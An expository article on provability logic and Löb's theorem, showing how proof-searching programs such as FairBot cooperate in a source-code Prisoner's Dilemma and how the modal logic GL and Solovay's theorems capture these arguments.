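# Provability logic and Löb's theorem as tools for analyzing self-referential agents

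## Programs that act on proofs about themselves

Provability logic studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Its central result is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Since about 2010, a small group of mathematicians and programmers has used both in decision theory to work out what a program does if it chooses its action by searching for proofs about its own behavior, or about the behavior of other programs that reason about it. A short calculation in the logic often gives the answer.

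The subject is usually introduced with a puzzle about two programs that can read each other's source code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. By Löb's theorem, they cooperate. Both outcomes look stable at first, since the programs could cooperate because each has a correct proof about the other, or defect because there is no cooperation to prove. The theorem's answer means little, however, without an exact definition of "can prove".

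### The game and three players

The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are (2,2) if both cooperate, (1,1) if both defect, (0,3) if only the first cooperates, and (3,0) if only the second does. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

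Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who helped develop the theory, describes a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which each person submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and each person collects whatever their program wins. The argument for defection no longer holds automatically, because the opponent's move may depend on which program a person submits.

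A program could simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program that avoids this regress by cooperating if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and point out that it is brittle, because two people who write the same idea in slightly different code get mutual defection. Proofs let a program respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

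Three agents carry most of the discussion:

- CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent.
- DefectBot defects against every opponent.
- FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot.

FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so if the axioms prove only true sentences, it never receives the payoff of 0. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with CooperateBot, getting 2 points when it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

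Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posed a version of the puzzle in 2010 in *AI cooperation in practice*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself to an unpublished draft of his. According to *Robust Cooperation* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, LaVictoire presented a related agent at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. The participants' attempts to improve it led to a general class of agents that provability logic can describe, and their paper appeared in January 2014. In 2015 LaVictoire wrote a primer, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, to explain why a 1955 theorem appeared so often in the institute's papers. Its short answer, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, is that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats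 its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

### Proofs as numbers

Provability is always relative to a proof system, here Peano Arithmetic (PA). Besides the usual logical symbols, its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor function s, which adds one to a number, so 2 is written s(s(0)). *Provability Logic* (Church, 2022) lists the axioms. Zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Addition obeys x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), and multiplication obeys a similar pair of rules. Induction applies to every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of s(x) whenever it holds of x, then it holds of all numbers.

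A formal proof is a finite list of formulas. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, chiefly modus ponens, which infers B from A and A → B. For instance, to prove 1 + 1 = 2, one rewrites s(0) + s(0) as s(s(0) + 0) by the second rule for addition, and then as s(s(0)) by the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system partly by the requirement that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a given list of formulas is a proof. A program can therefore search for proofs by brute force, going through all finite strings of symbols and keeping those the procedure accepts.

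PA's formulas are about numbers, so a formula about proofs needs a numerical code for each proof. Church uses prime factorization. Each symbol has its own number, and the code of a string of symbols is the product of the first prime raised to the number of the first symbol, the second prime raised to the number of the second symbol, and so on. If the symbol 0 has number 1 and the symbol = has number 2, the formula 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone who factors 90 recovers the formula, because a number has only one factorization into primes. The same method turns a list of formula codes, and hence a whole proof, into a single number. The code of φ is usually written ⌜φ⌝.

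"The number p codes a proof of the formula with code a" is now a relation between two numbers that can be checked mechanically. PA can express every such relation by a formula, here Prf(a, p). For any particular a and p, PA proves either that the relation holds or that it doesn't, whichever is true. The arithmetical sentence □φ is short for "there is a number p such that Prf(⌜φ⌝, p)", which means that PA has a proof of φ, of any length.

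Barasz and colleagues treat an agent X as a formula with one free variable. X cooperates with Y if substituting Y's code for the variable gives a true sentence, and defects if it gives a false one. This sentence is written [X(Y)=C], and its negation is written [X(Y)=D]. CooperateBot can be the formula x = x, which is true of every input, and DefectBot can be its negation. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) observe that every program can be represented this way by some formula of arithmetic. Using formulas also avoids a practical problem, because a program that searches through all proofs and finds none never stops, whereas □φ is either true or false. A FairBot that runs on a computer must limit the length of the proofs it searches, which introduces further complications.

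### Provable, provably provable, and true

Three claims about a sentence φ are easy to confuse. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, means that φ has a proof in PA. "PA proves □φ" means that PA has a proof of a different sentence, which states that φ has a proof. "φ is true" means that φ holds in the natural numbers, whether or not it has a proof.

The programs in Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* return 1 if they find a proof that both will return the same value, and 0 if the search fails. One commenter argued that a program about to return 0 could reason that the other must also return 0, so the values agree, and that this reasoning amounts to the missing proof. The reply was that this confused truth with provability. Two programs can both return 0 without either having a proof that they will.

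Soundness connects the claims. A proof system is sound if it proves only true sentences. PA is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths. So if PA proves φ, then φ is true. If PA proves □φ, then □φ is true, which means that PA proves φ. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency, which is only the absence of contradictions. Let ⊥ be a fixed false sentence, such as 0 = 1, so that □⊥ is the statement that PA is inconsistent. Adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom produces a system that is consistent but not sound, because □⊥ is false.

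Some true sentences are not provable in PA. One is ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. For the same reason, PA does not prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ, although anyone who accepts that PA is sound will accept them all. When φ is ⊥, the sentence is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

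### The derivability conditions

Nearly every argument about □ rests on three facts about PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb formulated them to replace a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939.

(D1) If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. For example, PA proves 1 + 1 = 2. A number p codes this proof, and PA can prove by calculation that p codes a proof of 1 + 1 = 2. PA therefore proves that such a number exists.

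(D2) PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Writing a proof of φ → ψ after a proof of φ and adding one line of modus ponens gives a proof of ψ, and PA proves that this always works. Let φ be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, and let ψ say that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. PA proves φ → ψ, since subtracting 3 from an odd number above 5 leaves an even number above 2, so D1 and D2 give PA ⊢ □φ → □ψ. This holds whether or not PA proves Goldbach's conjecture.

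(D3) PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1 proved within PA, as a theorem about PA's own proofs. It holds even when φ has no proof. For example, PA does not prove ⊥, so D1 does not apply to ⊥, but PA still proves □⊥ → □□⊥, which means that if there were a proof of ⊥, there would also be a proof that such a proof exists.

D1 applies only when φ has a proof. It is easy to misread as the sentence φ → □φ, "if φ is true, then it is provable", which can be false. For example, if φ is ¬□⊥, then φ is true but □φ is false.

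A match between FairBot and DefectBot shows why one sometimes needs a system stronger than PA. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, however, because it would have to prove ¬□[DB(FB)=C], where DB is DefectBot and FB is FairBot. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if PA could prove that some sentence is unprovable in PA, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

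Suppose we add the consistency of PA, ¬□⊥, as an axiom. PA proves that DefectBot never cooperates, so PA ⊢ [DB(FB)=C] → ⊥. By D1, PA also proves that this conditional is provable, and D2 then gives PA ⊢ □[DB(FB)=C] → □⊥. The contrapositive is ¬□⊥ → ¬□[DB(FB)=C]. PA with the added axiom therefore proves ¬□[DB(FB)=C], and hence that FairBot defects.

PA with this axiom is the system PA+1. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. Likewise, PA+n is equivalent to PA plus the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. This axiom implies the weaker consistency axioms by D3.

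### How a formula can contain its own code

The diagonal lemma, a standard result, lets FairBot's definition mention FairBot without circularity. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). That is, ψ is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property F expresses.

Church's proof builds ψ directly. Let d be the function that takes the code of any formula A(x) to the code of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence formed by replacing A's variable with A's own code. This function is computable, so PA can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "F holds of d(x)", and let ψ be B(⌜B⌝). Then ψ is the sentence "F holds of d(⌜B⌝)", and d(⌜B⌝) is the code of B(⌜B⌝), which is ψ itself. PA can prove each of these steps, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝).

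English allows the same construction, as Church notes in discussing an example in the style of the philosopher W. V. Quine. We can write the phrase "is unprovable when preceded by its quotation" first in quotation marks and then without them. The result is a sentence about a string of words, and that string is the sentence itself, even though it doesn't contain "I" or "this sentence".

The counterpart for programs is Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own source code. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, this works even when the programming language has no built-in command for it. The program stores a text t, which is a copy of the whole program with a blank where t should be. When it runs, it puts t, in quotation marks, into the blank in t, and the result is its complete source code. Programmers call this quining. *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, a set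 of draft sections from 2012, uses the theorem to justify definitions such as "let A be a program that searches for a proof that A returns 1". The phrase is shorthand for the claim that there is a program that searches for proofs about the program with a certain code, and that code is its own. The theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

FairBot needs a slightly more general form of the lemma, because its formula must keep a free variable for the opponent. Let G(z, x) be the formula "PA proves the sentence that results from putting the number z into the formula with code x". If x is the opponent's code and z is FairBot's, then G is FairBot's condition for cooperating. The only task left is to make z the code of the formula under construction. The diagonal construction does this exactly as before, with x carried along untouched, and it produces a formula FB(x) for which PA proves FB(x)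 ↔ G(⌜FB⌝, x). For any opponent X, that equivalence reads:

[FB(X)=C] ↔ □[X(FB)=C]

So FairBot exists, and it has exactly one action against each opponent, since the sentence on the right is either true or false. The right side is true for CooperateBot, so FairBot cooperates, and false for DefectBot, so FairBot defects. When FairBot plays another copy of itself, the equivalence becomes [FB(FB)=C] ↔ □[FB(FB)=C]. The sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is then true exactly when PA proves it, and the definition doesn't show whether PA does.

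## Löb's theorem and its proof

The outcome of FairBot's match against a copy of itself depends on a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability. Gödel constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and showed that it is true but that PA cannot prove it. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether PA proves every sentence H for which PA ⊢ H ↔ □H.

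The equivalence alone doesn't seem to decide the matter. If H has a proof, both sides are true, and if it has none, both sides are false. We can at least rule out that PA refutes H. A proof of ¬H would yield a proof of ¬□H, and a system that proves some sentence to be unprovable can also prove its own consistency. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), suggest that Henkin probably saw this, since he asked only whether the sentence was "provable or independent" (neither proved nor refuted by the system).

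### Two answers to Henkin

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula we use to express provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that the system proves P(a) exactly when a is the code of a provable sentence. This test admits some strange formulas. In a simplified example that Henkin suggested, we use diagonalization to find a number q that codes the sentence "q ≠ q, and q codes a provable sentence". Let P(x) be "x ≠ q, and x codes a provable sentence". P differs from ordinary provability at most at q. The sentence with code q is refutable, so a consistent system doesn't prove it, and P therefore passes Kreisel's test. But P(q) is the sentence with code q, so it attributes P to itself, and the system refutes it. A similar construction with "x = q, or x codes a provable sentence" produces a sentence that the system proves.

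In a 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "x is provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "x is provable", even if both are true of the same sentences. The question was still open for the standard formula, "some number codes a proof of x".

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed conditions on the provability formula and proved that Henkin's sentence is provable whenever they hold. This settled Henkin's problem without defining what it means to express provability. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, considers this the beauty of Löb's paper, because a reader only has to recognize that the standard formula meets the conditions. Some irrelevant formulas, such as x = x, meet them too, but this doesn't affect the result, which holds for every formula that meets the conditions. Löb's paper has five conditions, but Halbach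 and Visser point out that D1, D2 and D3 are enough. Kreisel's refutable example violates D2.

Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. A referee suggested a more general statement, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was the referee.

### The theorem and a ten-line proof

Löb's theorem: for every sentence φ, if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

This answers Henkin's question immediately. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by the theorem it proves H.

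The converse of the theorem is trivial, because a system that proves φ also proves that anything implies φ. PA therefore proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. For instance, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture. The same limit applies to an agent reasoning about its own proofs.

To prove the theorem, assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x codes a provable sentence, then φ" to get a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of these lines:

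1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2 from line 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 applied to the right side of line 3.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the assumption that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. □ψ, by D1 from line 8.
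10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ, including false sentences. They show that if ψ is provable, so is φ. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to remove the box from φ.

### Curry's paradox

If we replace "provable" with "true" in this proof, we get a paradox, which Löb's paper includes, again at the referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, so if B is true, A is true. Since we supposed B is true, A is true. This shows, without any supposition, that if B is true, A is true. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true.

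The argument uses no information about A, so A could be any sentence. In *Inference* (2021), the philosopher Graham Priest gives the example "Julius Caesar was a frog", which the argument would prove. Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), the argument doesn't use negation, so changing the rules for "not" doesn't block it.

The paradox is named after the logician Haskell Curry, who published versions about properties in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), Löb and Peter Geach, both in 1955, were the first to show that the notion of truth is enough to produce it. The entry's notes quote Johan van Benthem on a "strange anti-parallel" with Gödel, who went from a known paradox about truth to a theorem about provability, whereas Löb went from his theorem to the paradox.

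Curry's paradox doesn't produce a contradiction in arithmetic because provability obeys weaker rules than truth seems to. The paradox depends on freely inferring B from "B is true" and "B is true" from B. For provability, D1 permits only the inference from a theorem ψ to the theorem □ψ. PA has no general rule for inferring ψ from □ψ, even under a supposition. The proof of Löb's theorem must therefore use boxed sentences, and at line 6 it reaches □φ where Curry's argument reaches A. It can go further only if PA proves □φ → φ. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove this when φ is 0 = 1, so the argument stops at □φ.

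If PA proved □φ → φ for every φ, the ten-line proof would yield a proof of every sentence. For the same reason, no formula of arithmetic can define truth. If, for some formula T(x), PA proved T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ, it could carry out Curry's argument in full.

Priest thinks this standard account leaves something unexplained. The usual response to the paradox denies that "φ is true if and only if φ" holds for every φ. But every instance of □φ → φ is true, and one would expect a good axiom system for arithmetic to prove such truths. Priest points to systems with a nonstandard logic in which modus ponens can fail and a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Some of them prove every true sentence of arithmetic and every instance of □φ → φ. A serious drawback is that they also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation. Löb's proof fails in these systems, and in 2021 nobody knew whether they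 prove Henkin's sentence. FairBot searches for proofs in PA, which uses ordinary logic, so its behavior doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate.

### The theorem inside PA, and Gödel's second theorem

Löb's theorem is a statement about PA, but PA can prove a version of it:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

This sentence is a theorem of PA for every φ, whether or not PA proves □φ → φ. It can therefore be used as a step in longer proofs, and the modal logic GL takes it as an axiom.

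One way to prove L, the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ, in PA is to formalize the ten lines above. Halbach and Visser and Church instead derive it from Löb's theorem, by which it is enough to show that PA ⊢ □L → L. Reasoning in PA, suppose □L and □(□φ → φ). We need to derive □φ. D3 turns the second supposition into □□(□φ → φ), which with □L and D2 gives □□φ. D2 also turns the second supposition into □□φ → □φ, and □φ follows.

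The formalized version implies the original theorem. If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then D1 gives PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ), the formalized version gives PA ⊢ □φ, and modus ponens gives PA ⊢ φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, Löb's theorem becomes "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves ⊥". A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency. The formalized version becomes □¬□⊥ → □⊥, so PA itself proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a course can prove Löb's theorem first and then derive Gödel's from it, although Gödel's came 24 years earlier.

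Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, which means that PA has no proof of φ. But if PA has no proof of φ, adding ¬φ to it cannot create a contradiction, so PA + ¬φ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬φ must be inconsistent. Hence ¬φ contradicts the axioms of PA, and PA proves φ.

### FairBot against itself

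By the definition of FairBot, PA proves [FB(FB)=C] ↔ □[FB(FB)=C]. This makes "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" a Henkin sentence. Since PA proves □[FB(FB)=C] → [FB(FB)=C], Löb's theorem gives

PA ⊢ [FB(FB)=C]

and FairBot cooperates with itself.

This one-line proof relies on the fact that both players are the same program, so that a single sentence describes what each of them does. Barasz and colleagues regard this as an accident that hides how the cooperation works, and they give a second proof for two separate programs, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so PA proves both □B → A and □A → B. The argument then runs as follows:

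1. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from the two conditionals.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because A ∧ B implies A and implies B, so D1 and D2 apply.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

This argument uses only the two conditionals as facts about the programs. The programs can be written in different languages and number their formulas differently, as long as PA can prove that each cooperates when there is a proof that the other does. Two FairBots therefore cooperate even if they have no code in common, unlike two CliqueBots. According to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, Duclaux and colleagues have formalized proof-based cooperation in the proof checker Lean 4, and their software automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

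### Why there is no infinite regress

Many people expect the two FairBots to get stuck. FB₁'s action depends on whether there is a proof about FB₂, whose action depends on whether there is a proof about FB₁, and so on. Levine notes that this picture gives no starting point for constructing a proof.

The regress would occur if each program ran the other, but a proof about a program need not trace the program's steps. It can use a general fact, such as that FairBot cooperates if a certain proof exists, without first establishing that the proof exists. Löb's theorem turns this conditional fact into a proof that FairBot cooperates.

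In this case, the sentence ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose that ψ has a proof in PA. By D3, PA also proves that ψ is provable, and combining the two proofs gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot's search would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. So if ψ is provable, both cooperate, which is equivalent to ψ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so ψ is provable, and both FairBots do cooperate. The proof is finite, but a FairBot with a limit on its search will find it only if the limit is high enough.

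### Why mutual defection is not a second solution

Let p stand for [FB(FB)=C]. The equivalence p ↔ □p seems to allow two outcomes. Either p is provable and true, or p has no proof, so both programs' searches fail and both defect. A game theorist might compare this to a game with two equilibria, where the players' expectations determine which one they reach.

The comparison fails because the axioms and rules of PA, not anyone's choice, determine whether p is provable, and Löb's theorem shows that it is. Mutual defection looked possible only because the equivalence, read as a claim about truth values, omits the other facts about □ that the theorem uses.

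Löb's theorem favors cooperation, although the two actions look symmetrical, because the same argument fails for defection. That argument would need PA to prove □¬p → ¬p, or "if there is a proof that the FairBots defect, then they defect". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove ¬p. But if PA proved ¬p, it would also prove ¬□p, and hence its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it would then be inconsistent and would prove every sentence, including p. FairBot would find a proof of p and cooperate, despite the proof of mutual defection.

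Barasz and colleagues attribute the broken symmetry to FairBot's "positive criterion for action", meaning that it needs a proof in order to cooperate and defects by default. Suppose we reverse the roles and write a program that defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Let d be the sentence "this program defects against its copy". PA proves d ↔ □d, so by Löb's theorem it proves d, and two copies of the program defect against each other even though each cooperates by default. In both cases, Löb's theorem leads the copies to take whichever action the program ties to finding a proof.

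### FairBots with different proof systems

So far both FairBots have searched for proofs in PA. Suppose instead FB₁ searches in a system T and FB₂ in a system U. According to Barasz and colleagues, they still cooperate if some system S meets three conditions: Löb's theorem holds for S, everything provable in S is provable in both T and U, and S can prove this second condition.

The earlier argument then works with small changes. Reasoning in S, suppose that S proves A ∧ B. Then T proves B and U proves A, because both systems prove everything S proves. FB₁ therefore finds its proof in T and cooperates, and FB₂ finds its proof in U and cooperates, so A ∧ B holds. This shows that S proves "if S proves A ∧ B, then A ∧ B". By Löb's theorem for S, S proves A ∧ B. T and U therefore prove it too, so both programs find the proofs they need.

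T and U may even contradict each other. For example, let T be PA with the added axiom □⊥, and let U be PA+1, which has the axiom ¬□⊥. No consistent system contains both, but PA can serve as S because T and U both contain all its axioms. S can also be much weaker than PA. Visser favors as a base a theory that Sam Buss designed to capture polynomial-time computation. Gödel's reasoning can still be carried out naturally in that theory.

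A shared system guarantees cooperation between FairBots, but a FairBot whose system is unsound can still be exploited by other opponents. For example, an opponent that cooperates exactly when □⊥ is true always defects, because PA is consistent. But T has □⊥ as an axiom, so T proves that this opponent cooperates. A FairBot that searches for proofs in T will therefore cooperate with it and get 0 points.

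## The modal logic GL and its match with arithmetic

The arguments about FairBot used only propositional reasoning, the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem, so they did not depend on the details of PA's formula for provability. The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is a small formal system built from these laws. A modal logic adds an operator □ to propositional logic. In GL, □ stands for provability in PA, while in other modal logics it can stand for necessity or knowledge.

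### Axioms and rules

A formula of GL contains only propositional variables (p, q and so on), ⊥, the usual connectives and □. To turn it into a sentence of arithmetic, we choose an arithmetic sentence for each variable and read □ as PA's provability formula. We call this choice a realization, and write A* for the sentence that a realization * produces from the formula A. For example, if p stands for Goldbach's conjecture, □p becomes the sentence that PA proves the conjecture.

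Each axiom and rule of GL corresponds to a fact about PA:

| GL | PA |
|---|---|
| Axioms: all propositional tautologies | PA proves every tautology |
| Axiom K: □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A | Löb's theorem, formalized in PA |
| Modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B | PA has the same rule |
| Necessitation: from a theorem A, infer □A | D1 |

Necessitation, like D1, applies only to theorems, and GL does not prove p → □p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Provability Logic*, Löb's axiom first appeared in modal form in T. J. Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

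A short derivation shows how the system works. For any formulas A and B, GL proves □¬□A → □B:

1. ¬□A → ¬□⊥, because ⊥ → A is a tautology, so necessitation and K give □⊥ → □A.
2. □¬□A → □¬□⊥, by necessitation and K from line 1.
3. □¬□⊥ → □⊥, by Löb's axiom, since ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥.
4. □⊥ → □B, because ⊥ → B is a tautology.

This is the modal form of the earlier argument that PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and it applies to every other opponent too.

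D3 is missing from the table because GL can derive it. To get □A → □□A, let B be the formula A ∧ □A and apply Löb's axiom to B:

1. □B → □A, because B implies A.
2. A → (□B → B), from line 1, since A and □A together make up B.
3. □A → □(□B → B), by necessitation and K from line 2.
4. □(□B → B) → □B, by Löb's axiom.
5. □B → □□A, because B implies □A.
6. □A → □□A, from lines 3, 4 and 5.

A set of course notes on provability logic credits Dick de Jongh with this discovery. Many presentations still list □A → □□A as an axiom for convenience.

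### Why □A → A is missing

In 1933 Gödel suggested treating provability as a modal operator, using a system now called S4. One of S4's axioms is □A → A, which logics of knowledge often include too, since whatever someone knows is true.

Adding the axiom □A → A to GL would make the system inconsistent. Its instance □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, so necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's axiom would give □⊥. Modus ponens with □⊥ → ⊥ would then give ⊥.

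Every realization of □A → A is still true. The contradiction comes from necessitation, which would require PA to prove them all.

### Soundness and Solovay's theorem

Two theorems connect GL with PA.

Arithmetical soundness: if GL ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ A* for every realization *.

Arithmetical completeness (Robert Solovay, 1976): if PA ⊢ A* for every realization *, then GL ⊢ A.

The table above contains nearly the whole proof of soundness, since PA proves every realization of the axioms, and the rules preserve this property. Completeness is much harder to prove. It means that GL proves every general law of provability that this language can express and PA can prove.

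The match extends well beyond PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports a 1991 result by de Jongh and others about systems that prove a limited form of induction and the existence of 2ˣ for every x. GL is the logic of every such system that proves no false sentence of the form "some number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. FairBots that search for proofs in set theory or in a weak fragment of PA therefore obey the same laws, if their systems meet these conditions.

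A system that proves its own inconsistency obeys an extra law. Let T again be PA with the added axiom □⊥. T proves that T is inconsistent, and hence that every sentence has a proof in T. So T proves that a FairBot searching for proofs in T cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot. In fact, this FairBot defects against DefectBot, because T has no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

### How Solovay's proof works

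Solovay proved that if GL does not prove A, then some realization of A is unprovable in PA. He started from Krister Segerberg's 1971 theorem that if GL does not prove A, then A is false at the top of some finite tree of "worlds". Every variable is either true or false at each world, and □B is true at a world when B is true at every world below it.

We call the top world 1 and add a world 0 above it. Solovay defined a function h that starts at world 0. At step m, h moves to a world w below its current position if m codes a PA proof of the sentence "h does not settle at w". Otherwise, h stays where it is. The definition refers to h itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. Since h only moves down and the tree is finite, h settles at exactly one world, and PA proves this. Let S_w be the sentence "h settles at w".

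PA also proves two facts that link these sentences to □:

- If h settles at w, and v is below w, then PA does not prove ¬S_v. Every provable sentence has infinitely many proofs, so h would eventually reach a proof of ¬S_v and move to v.
- If h settles at a world w other than 0, then PA proves that h settles somewhere below w. A proof of ¬S_w must have brought h to w, and PA can also verify by calculation that h arrived there.

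These two facts make □ behave in arithmetic as it does in the tree. Solovay's realization replaces each variable p with "h settles at a world where p is true". Induction on the length of B shows that, for each world w other than 0, PA proves S_w → B* if B is true at w and S_w → ¬B* if B is false at w. A is false at world 1, so PA proves S_1 → ¬A*.

In reality h never moves. If it settled at a world w other than 0, PA would have proved the false sentence ¬S_w, which is impossible because PA is sound. PA therefore does not prove ¬S_1, since h would otherwise have moved. A proof of A* would give a proof of ¬S_1, so PA does not prove A* either.

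For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. The formula fails at world 1 of a tree with two worlds below it, where p is true only at world 2. The realization turns p into "h settles at world 2". This sentence is false because h never moves, so PA does not prove it. PA does not refute it either, because a refutation would make h move.

### What the two theorems offer for analyzing agents

Soundness turns a derivation in GL into a proof about actual programs. Let p stand for "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and q for "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁", and let F be the formula (p ↔ □q) ∧ (q ↔ □p), which describes both programs. GL proves

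(F ∧ □F) → (p ∧ q)

by the same Löbian argument as before. PA proves F* from the definitions of the two programs, and it proves □F* by D1. Soundness then gives a PA proof that both cooperate. The boxed copy of F is needed because each program's action depends on what PA can prove about the other, so PA must be able to use the definitions inside its proofs.

By completeness, if GL does not prove a formula, then PA fails to prove at least one of its realizations. But this need not be the realization we care about, as the Arbital page on provability logic points out. For example, although GL does not prove p → □p, PA does prove it when p is "FairBot cooperates with X", because p is then equivalent to a sentence of the form □q, and D3 applies. We can therefore learn little about an agent from GL's failure to prove a formula unless the formula includes the agent's definition.

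Closed formulas are an exception because they have no variables, so each has only one realization. GL proves a closed formula exactly when PA proves the corresponding sentence. The fixed-point theorem often reduces a question about agents to a closed formula.

Soundness and completeness together also make it easier to work out what GL proves. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers studying self-referential agents, recommends reasoning about PA and transferring the result to GL instead of memorizing the axioms. For example, suppose GL proves □A → A. By soundness, PA proves every realization of □A → A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves every realization of A. By completeness, GL proves A.

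### GLS, the logic of what is true

An agent's action depends on which sentences are true, and PA cannot prove every true sentence. For instance, FairBot defects against DefectBot, but the sentence stating this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which GL does not prove.

Solovay's paper also gave a logic for truth, now called GLS or simply S. Its axioms are all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. Without necessitation, the earlier contradiction cannot arise. GLS proves □⊥ → ⊥, but not □(□⊥ → ⊥), which would mean that PA proves its own consistency. Solovay's second completeness theorem is:

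GLS ⊢ A if and only if A* is true for every realization *.

In *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions*, Onoprienko and Vereshchagin (2026) find the same division in a richer language that also describes problems and their solutions. The part of their system that deals only with propositions is GL when they require PA to prove every realization, and GLS when they require only that every realization be true.

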